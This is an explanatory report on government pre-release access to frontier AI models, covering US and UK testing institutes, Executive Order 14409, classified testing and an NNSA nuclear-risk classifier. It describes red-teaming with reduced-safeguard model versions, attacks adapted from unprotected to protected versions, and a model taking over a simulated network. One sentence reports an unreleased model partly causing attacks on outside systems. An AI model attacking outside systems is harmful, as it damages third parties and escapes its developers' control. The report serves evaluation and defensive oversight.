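# Which governments receive privileged early access to frontier AI models

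## What early government access to an AI model is

Early government access to an AI model means any government use or testing of the model before its developer releases it generally. It concerns frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and most of the other companies whose models governments want to see early have their headquarters in the United States, so the US government is their home government.

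Early government access to frontier AI models dates from 2023, when the British and American governments each founded an institute to test them. It depends mostly on voluntary agreements. The developer decides which governments see a model early, what they may do with it and for how long. The US government has usually come first and the UK second, while the European Union, other allies and the Global South have had less access, later access or none.

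### The government bodies involved

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models for national-security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That title has been the centre's official name since October 2026, but most documents about early access call it CAISI or the US AI Safety Institute, its name until June 2025.

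The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers electronic intelligence and helps protect the government's classified networks. Its director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of hacking ability and so count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Like CAISI, it tests models by agreement with their developers.

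Two European Union bodies have an interest in early access to frontier models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, and developers that break the rules risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps member states and EU institutions prepare for and respond to cyberattacks. It does not supervise AI developers, so its interest is in whether it could use a frontier model for defence.

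### Four things that go by the name of access

Officials and reporters say a government has "access" to an AI model when it gets a briefing, receives test results, can test the model itself, or has a model its agencies can use. A government with one of these kinds of access doesn't necessarily have the others.

A briefing is the most limited form of early access. The developer tells officials what a model can do and what concerns it has about the model, but the officials don't use the model themselves. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) mentioned "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities. It is unclear from this statement whether any official had used the model.

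Test results also reach people who have no access to the model. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, specialists from the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at hacking tasks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Other governments get the published version, which can be incomplete. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an account of the first joint test, contains only American findings on biology because the British institute chose not to publish its own.

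In pre-deployment testing, government staff run their own tests on a model before its release. They normally do this through a hosted connection, which means the model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and the testers send it text and get text back without needing a copy of it. In the o1 test, the testers' software sent the model a task and a description of the tools it could use, turned the reply into a command, ran the command inside a sealed-off virtual environment, and sent the outcome back to the model. This cycle repeated until the model finished the task or used up its allowance.

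In operational use, an agency uses the model for its own work, such as searching its software for security flaws, so it needs the model for longer than testing would require and on real systems. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to make covered frontier models available, where appropriate, to federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. Permission to test a model does not include permission for operational use. OpenAI gave both CAISI and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, for the stated purpose of evaluating its cyber abilities and safeguards.

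### What a tester receives

Early access can differ in which version of the model a government receives. When a model refuses to write malicious code, a tester learns little about whether it could have written it. Testers therefore often ask for a reduced-safeguard version, a copy from which the developer has removed some refusals and filters. Developers "frequently" supply one to CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic has gone further, giving CAISI and the UK AISI a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so that they could develop an attack on the unprotected version and then adapt it to the protected ones, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A government that gets only the ordinary version can test whether the safeguards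 hold, but it will probably underestimate what the model can do without them.

The version a government tests before release may also be unfinished, so it can differ from the one the public gets. The version of o1 that the institutes tested had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, and it lacked some of the protections planned for release. The testers rewrote their prompts to work around the faults, and warned that a version better suited to tool use might score higher. After publishing its results on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute received a newer checkpoint, a later saved state of the model.

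The length of early access also varies. The o1 testers first ran a small set of tasks, read the results by hand, and corrected their prompts and environments. They then ran the full set, corrected more faults, and ran everything again before writing up. They described their testing period as limited and wrote that a longer one would allow clearer conclusions. Executive Order 14409 allows the US government up to 30 days of access before other partners. Work on safeguards can take much longer. AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025 through two product launches, in July and August.

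Help from the developer matters nearly as much. During those months the two teams met about once a week, and according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI prototype safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned off the account bans that an ordinary user would have faced for repeatedly sending such requests. Anthropic supplied design documents, lists of known weaknesses and live scores from its classifiers, the programs that flag forbidden requests, and was in daily contact during critical phases. AISI confirmed that its evaluations benefited from non-public tools and details of this kind. But these accounts come from two developers and their two closest government partners, so a government arranging its first test should get such help written into the terms before counting on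 it.

None of this requires the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it up, and developers rarely hand them over. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or records and make more copies, and the developer cannot take the weights back. If the developer hosts the model, it can log requests, swap in a new version or end the arrangement. In a security statement for its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of all personnel with access to its models, which would be hard to maintain if a foreign government had a copy on its own machines. Executive Order 14409 reflects the same concerns by subjecting the government's own access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

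This arrangement makes governments dependent on the developer, which can switch off a model, and on the developer's home government, which can order it to do so. This happened in June 2026, when a US export control directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all customers.

### Where a government can stand

For any one model, a government will be in one of five positions, or sometimes in two at once.

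- **Alone and first.** One government has the model before any other government and before any outside company. Executive Order 14409 creates this position for the United States. Breaking Defense (2026) described the 30 days as a period before publication, for agencies and private partners alike, but in the order's text they come before release to the partners, which puts the government ahead of everybody. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, calls this a "preview before the preview" in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.
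- **Alongside another tester.** Two governments test the same unreleased model in the same period. Britain stood here with the United States for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Each institute ran its own tests, and both gave the developer their findings before release.
- **Among trusted partners.** A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a restricted model before general release, or instead of it. A government is in this position when one of its agencies is on the list. If only its banks or power companies are, the country gains some protection and the government itself may still have seen nothing.
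- **Holding a legal power to ask.** The AI Office can require information and documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act and can evaluate a model under Article 92. The grounds are public, whereas the American threshold is secret. But developers are reluctant to open a model to a body that regulates them, as RUSI observes, and a right to ask still leaves the AI Office without the model until somebody uses that right.
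- **Served only at public release.** The government gets the model when any customer does and on the same terms. Most of the world's governments are here for most models.

A government that has early access can lose it. Britain tested alongside another tester in 2024, but its AISI reportedly had no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model launched in September 2026. The AI Office's legal power to request access does not guarantee early access either, and it may first see a particular model on the day it goes on sale.

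### Why the order began to matter more in 2026

For most models before 2026, a government without early access was at little disadvantage, because it got the model on release day and could read the published tests. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as a general-purpose model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It did not plan to make the model generally available, so governments without early access had no release day to wait for. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

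Anthropic instead gave access through Project Glasswing, a trusted-partner programme for defensive security work. Its launch partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and Apple, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All eleven are headquartered in the United States, and none is a government. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so here too access did not involve handing over the weights.

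Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. In 3 of 10 attempts, the model also took over a simulated company network from start to finish, a 32-step job that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-protected target.

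A place on the list therefore had a practical value that early access to a chatbot never had. Those on the list could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers got similar tools, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. Others also benefited when a browser or operating system was fixed, because the update protects everyone who installs it, but no company in California was going to scan software used only by another country's tax office or electricity grid.

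RUSI is more sceptical and warns against treating pre-release access as inherently better. Tests before release reveal a limited amount, and some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing in on the frontier in cyber benchmarks. Attention to the newest model can also draw effort away from basics such as authentication and resistance to phishing. These are good reasons not to overrate a few weeks of testing, but they apply less to operational use, where each extra week gives more time to find and fix flaws.

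The US then began to formalise the order of access. The June executive order offered the US government first access, and by early August the White House had completed the voluntary testing framework that the order called for (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). When Mythos 5.1 appeared in September, only selected American organisations could use it at first, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that American testing organisations had received the model while the UK's AISI had not. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just the week before, so when Britain got access now depended on which company had built the model.

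### Dates

- **November 2023:** The UK and the US each found an AI Safety Institute.
- **August 2024:** NIST announces agreements for access to major new Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release.
- **November 2024:** The two institutes publish their first joint pre-deployment test, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- **June 2025:** The US institute becomes CAISI, with the emphasis moving from safety to "secure innovation", as Carvao (2025) put it.
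- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- **5 May 2026:** CAISI announces testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409; Anthropic extends Mythos access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.
- **12 June 2026:** The US Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifts the order on 30 June.
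- **August 2026:** The White House confirms that its voluntary testing framework is complete.
- **1 September 2026:** Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1, reportedly without a pre-release test by AISI.
- **6 October 2026:** Anthropic begins moving Glasswing members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a wider security programme.
- **12 October 2026:** Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials will leave the renamed CAISI for the White House.
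- **9 November 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

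## Agreeing terms with the US government

A developer can give the US government an unreleased model under a testing agreement with CAISI or through the voluntary framework that officials drew up under Executive Order 14409. The NSA decides which models the framework covers. Five companies had CAISI agreements by May 2026. The White House has not published the framework, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the order and from people briefed on a White House meeting in August.

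### From promises to agreements

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their systems before release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see the 2026 order as continuing that approach but shifting the focus to cybersecurity and national security. However, a company could keep its 2023 commitment by testing the model itself, without letting any official use it.

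In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a memorandum records what two parties intend to do, usually without giving either a right to sue. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each set up a framework for the institute to access the company's major new models before and after release. The institute and each company would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. NIST announced no minimum testing period or definition of a "major" new model, which probably left both largely to the developer.

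On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and research on AI security. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers "may" supply versions with reduced safeguards. A tester who needs such a version therefore still depends on the company's willingness to supply it. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

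By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. Some were of unreleased models, but CAISI has not said how many. It also evaluates models that are already public, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the total does not show how often American companies gave it a model early.

The Commerce Department also renegotiated the older agreements. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI now "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The department said the new terms followed the Commerce secretary's directives to CAISI and President Trump's AI Action Plan, but it did not describe the changes in detail. NIST had presented the 2024 memoranda as building on a Biden executive order and the 2023 commitments, so it is not surprising that a new administration wanted different terms. CAISI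 also had a new director, Chris Fall, who took over after Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, reportedly lost the post within four days.

### What Executive Order 14409 offers a developer

The day before CAISI announced the May agreements, news reports said the administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, which would have meant government approval before release. The order that Trump signed on 2 June was milder. Section 3(b), as printed in the Federal Register, told officials to design a framework with developers. Under it, access would work as follows:

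1. The developer asks whether its model is a "covered frontier model". It can ask while the model is still under development. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark and after consulting other officials. The order sets no deadline for the answer.
2. The developer and the government settle the conditions of access, including confidentiality, permitted use and nondisclosure.
3. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
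4. The developer works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model generally, if it intends to. The order sets no minimum or maximum length for the partner stage.

The order made the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responsible for designing this framework. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI. Testing under a company's existing CAISI agreement therefore may not satisfy the framework.

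The confidentiality duties mainly protect the developer, because they are conditions on the government's access. However, under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an official leaks a model's abilities to a competitor, the developer cannot sue under the order and would need to rely on a separate agreement or another law. Before handing anything over, the developer should therefore put in writing which agencies and contractors may use the model, what they may do with the results, and when their access ends.

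Under section 3(c), section 3 does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore decline to take part and release its model anyway. But the clause does not limit officials' powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

Levi and colleagues found no penalties in the order for companies that decline, but they warned that these companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming trusted partners themselves. Participation may therefore not be very voluntary for a company with large federal customers.

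The White House had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony after David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, reportedly objected that even a voluntary review was risky. That draft reportedly gave the government up to 90 days with a model, three times as long as the final order allows.

### What 30 days does to a launch date

Suppose a developer has a near-final model ready on 1 February 2027. It plans to spend a week on final checks, give trusted partners access on 8 February, and release the model generally on 8 March. The NSA has already told the developer that the model is covered, and the government uses its full period.

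| | No government window | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government receives the model | – | 1 February | 1 February |
| Trusted partners receive it | 8 February | 3 March | 2 May |
| General release | 8 March | 31 March | 30 May |

The 30-day window delays the launch by 23 days, because the developer would have spent the first seven on its own checks anyway. Under the abandoned draft, the delay could have reached 83 days. In general, the delay is the length of the window minus the time the developer would have taken between handing over the model and its first outside release. If the developer would have taken longer than the window, there is no delay.

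A developer could keep its original dates by handing over the model on 9 January, 30 days before the partners are due to get it, but the government would then be testing a version more than three weeks from being finished. Officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Testing later makes the results more reliable, but it puts the whole window at the point in the schedule where waiting hurts the developer most, and leaves little time to fix what the testers find.

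The calendar follows the order's text in counting the 30 days back from release to trusted partners. But CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described the previews as coming before public release, and other reports have used similar wording. If the framework works that way, the launch in this example does not move, because there are 35 days between 1 February and 8 March. Partners could start on 8 February, while the government is still testing. Outsiders can't tell which version applies without the framework's text, so a developer should settle this with officials before it announces a date.

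The NSA could also upset the schedule by taking weeks to decide whether the model is covered, and the order doesn't say whether a developer should wait for the answer. If testers find a serious problem on day 29, the order has no procedure for extending the window or requiring a repair, so the developer would have to choose between delaying voluntarily and releasing the model against official advice.

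Levi and colleagues advise developers to allow for the 30 days in their release plans and to consider which staff will need security clearances for the classified benchmarking. They also suggest that customers prepare for models to become available later. Developers should arrange clearances first, because these can take months and a developer without cleared staff may be unable to discuss why its model crossed the threshold.

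### The unpublished August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. On 4 August, three days after that period ended, White House staff went through the finished version with companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia took part, and another Fortune headline from that week also named Microsoft. Nolan reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. A source told her that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it.

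Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration had decided to share details of the framework only with companies in the process. The following account therefore relies mostly on unnamed people who knew about the meetings.

The framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Nolan's source said that it does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The order had based the threshold on hacking ability alone. The framework's definition may be wider, perhaps including biological or chemical risks, or it may be a loose summary of the same test. A developer whose model is strong in biology but ordinary at hacking would need to know which reading is correct.

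During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. If information leaked, the logs would help the developer and the government narrow down who could have been responsible. It is unclear whether the developer, a cloud company or the government would own the environment. If the government owned it, the developer might have to hand over the model's weights.

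Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, without specifying whose employees. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If he is right, the rule would address a gap in oversight, because companies often use powerful models internally before release, when few outside rules apply. An unreleased OpenAI model had been partly responsible for recent attacks on outside systems. But engineers could lose the use of their best model for a month, and the people best placed to fix a flaw might have trouble reproducing it.

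The phrase could also refer to government employees. The order directs officials to protect against insider risk when the government has access, which they could do by limiting who in government can open the model and keeping logs to back up the limit. This reading fits the order better, although Nolan's is closer to how a reporter would normally use "employees" in a story about companies. A developer should clarify the meaning before it agrees, since restricting its own employees would disrupt its work for a month, while restricting government employees would protect its property.

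Several agencies will share the review. The NSA has a key role, and its deputy director said the agency wants access to "all" AI models but would not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That goes well beyond the closed frontier models the framework covers. In October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is unclear what role, if any, the force will have in model access. A developer's nondisclosure terms have to cover more people as more agencies take part.

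### Why leaving out open-weight models is contentious

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. Developers of open-weight models therefore avoid the 30-day wait, which could help smaller companies catch up with the leaders. Nolan found that some of these companies still feared that customers would come to see closed models as "government-approved" and choose them for that reason. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

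The framework also drew a security objection, that it does not cover the open-weight models that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Including open models would probably not have changed this, because a voluntary American scheme has little to offer a Chinese developer.

The objection is stronger for American open-weight models. If testers find a dangerous ability after release, a developer can add filters to a closed model or withdraw it, but cannot recall open weights. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. CAISI's agreements may partly address this, since their public descriptions do not limit testing to closed models.

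### What the September accord adds

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. The document has one page of commitments and one of signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, as summarised by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

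- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking of other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

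None of these layers gives a government access to a model. An outside evaluator might see a model before release, but the reports describe no role for CAISI or the NSA and no duty to send them the evaluator's findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

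The accord may still affect access later. It mentions that future laws or regulations might make its measures compulsory, which Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read as leaving open a tougher federal regime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". For now, a developer's signature is little indication of whether the US government has seen a particular model.

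The companies involved in the three arrangements overlap but are not the same:

| Company | CAISI testing agreement by May 2026 | Named as taking part in the August meetings | Signed the September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes (Google DeepMind) | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes |
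| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |

### Should the framework be secret?

The White House declined to comment to Axios on its decision not to publish, but there is a reasonable case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the benchmark which hacking abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and perhaps which weaknesses it is worried about. Companies may also be more open about an unreleased product if they trust officials to keep the details private.

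These reasons apply best to the benchmark, which the order had already classified, and hardly at all to the rest. An attacker gains nothing from knowing when the 30 days start, which office receives a model, or whose employees lose access to it. According to ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations critical of the framework wrote to Trump on 9 September that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but asked him to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left.

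Their main economic complaint is that secrecy favours large companies. A developer that has read the framework can plan its launch, hire cleared staff and tell customers what to expect, while a smaller rival has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same criticism. When the administration issued the June order, it promised in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) that it was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, so the damage to them today may be small. It would grow as their models improved, because companies near the threshold most need to know the rules.

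Critics disagree about what else is wrong. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, called the process a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favours firmer federal rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge and co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act to do this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

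Thierer's charge is hard to assess while the text is secret. The order does not require permission or set a penalty, so formally the framework is not a licence. It would come close to one if agencies refused contracts to companies that did not take part, or if officials could hold up a launch by delaying an answer. Publishing the procedure would let outsiders check for both and would pose little security risk.

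The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) listed three things that outsiders could not establish: which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it prevents developers from sharing a model with foreign governments. Allied officials in London or Brussels who ask a developer for early access may therefore be told that it is impossible, and have no way to find out whether the US government forbade it or the company preferred not to grant it.

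## Testing unreleased models in classified settings

Governments run some tests of AI models in secret because the testers know things that the developer is not allowed to know. A nuclear-weapons expert can judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a bomb, but the expert's questions could reveal what the government is trying to protect. Tests of offensive hacking raise the same problem, since a demanding test might draw on techniques that an intelligence agency uses. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in 2024. The National Security Agency now has a classified benchmark for hacking ability.

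The experts' verdict on an answer can be secret too. Suppose a model trained on public text accurately describes something classified. The developer cannot tell that the description is accurate, because public sources contradict each other and many are wrong. If a government expert confirms it, the developer learns which public claim is true. Correcting a wrong answer also reveals information, because it narrows down the right one.

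### How a classified test works

US agencies have published little about how they run these tests, but the main steps can be inferred from the usual rules for classified work and a few public accounts.

The testers need security clearances, and so does anyone at the developer who will see the questions or the full results. The testers work in an accredited environment, meaning rooms and computers that security officials have approved for information up to a certain level of secrecy. These computers normally have no internet connection.

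Testers use most models through a hosted connection, but they can't send classified questions to the developer's ordinary servers. The developer, or a cloud company with accredited data centres, has to install a copy of the model inside the secure environment, on machines that most of the developer's staff cannot access. Testers could instead send only unclassified questions over an ordinary connection and judge the answers in a secure room. This would keep the weights with the developer, but the testers could not ask about anything secret, and the developer could see from its logs which subjects interested them.

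After a classified test, officials decide what the developer can be told. They can brief its cleared staff in full, give everyone else only the overall result, or write up the findings at a lower classification level. Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, directs officials to share their assessments of hacking ability with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which guarantees a developer very little. Without a prior agreement, a company could learn that its model has a serious problem but not what the problem is. Before the test, it should agree with officials on a minimum report that its uncleared engineers can act on, and on who will delete the copy of the model afterwards.

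### Nuclear risk and the classifier that followed

Anthropic's work with the NNSA is the best-documented case. It began in April 2024 with red teaming of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which experts attacked the model to find its faults. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet the month before, so this first round was not early access. The NNSA kept testing Claude models for more than a year, and some of the later ones may have been unreleased.

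After the first year, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. The NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

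Checking the classifier was harder than building it, because the NNSA could not show Anthropic everything it knew and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They used invented conversations instead. Anthropic generated test prompts from the NNSA's examples, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labelled the prompts, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

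In this test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts it mislabeled were 5.2% of the harmful ones, which implies that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. A set of 300 prompts would therefore include only about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% could label all 80 correctly by chance.

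Because almost all real conversations are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real catches. Suppose that 10 out of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects are dangerous. A false-alarm rate of 1% would then produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten real catches. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second program, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

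Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, when it was running on limited traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. People outside the United States presumably benefit from the classifier too, although their governments had no part in the tests.

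The case is good evidence that secret testing can lead to something useful that a company could not have made alone. It is much weaker evidence about the models' capabilities, because Anthropic gave figures for the classifier but none for the red teaming. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Claude 3 Sonnet offered real help with a weapon, or whether later models offered more.

### The TRAINS taskforce and the CAISI agreements

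The NNSA tests involved one agency and one company. On 20 November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, set up a taskforce to bring more of the government's expertise into testing. It is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* listed the founding members:

- the Commerce Department, whose AI Safety Institute took the chair;
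- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The agencies share expertise and equipment, develop new tests, and carry out joint risk assessments and red teaming. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the taskforce's ten laboratories, described it as an opportunity for experts to evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024). Neither NIST nor the laboratory reported any results from a joint test.

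Because of the taskforce, many more people than CAISI's own staff may see a model that a developer gives to CAISI. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. They have expertise that a small testing centre would struggle to hire, but the developer's nondisclosure terms have to cover them too.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow testing of unreleased models in classified environments. NSA specialists could then put secret questions to a model themselves, whereas in the 2024 o1 test they read transcripts of unclassified tasks. NIST did not report whether any classified testing had taken place, or how many of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations were classified. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that the Commerce Department removed its web page about the agreements later in May without explanation.

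### The NSA's benchmark

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 called for a classified benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them). The NSA helps design it, and the NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as covered frontier models. The officials the director must consult all work for the government.

The Federation of American Scientists criticised this combination of roles in an October memo. If the NSA sets the threshold too low or misreads a result, a harmless model is delayed and officials waste their time, while the opposite mistake means a dangerous model is released without the extra precautions. Nobody outside the agencies has the access to catch either mistake. Developers cannot examine the tests or check that the NSA treats their competitors the same way, and the Federation warned that this gives them less reason to volunteer.

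As a remedy, the memo proposed handing the technical work to federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure computers. The developer would give its model directly to the centre, which would run the classified tests in an isolated environment, keep full logs, and report that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is "undetermined". The NSA director would still make the final decision. The memo suggested a budget of $30–75 million for the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

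This would probably catch some errors and leave a record that a congressional committee could examine later. It would provide less independence than the Federation hoped, because the centres depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI companies. They would find it easier to resist a developer that wanted a lenient result than to tell the NSA that its benchmark was poor.

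In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, asked the administration whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal a failed result or fix the model. They wanted an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. The same format would suit test results, with the tasks and scores in the annex and a public part giving the model's name, the dates, the agencies involved and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

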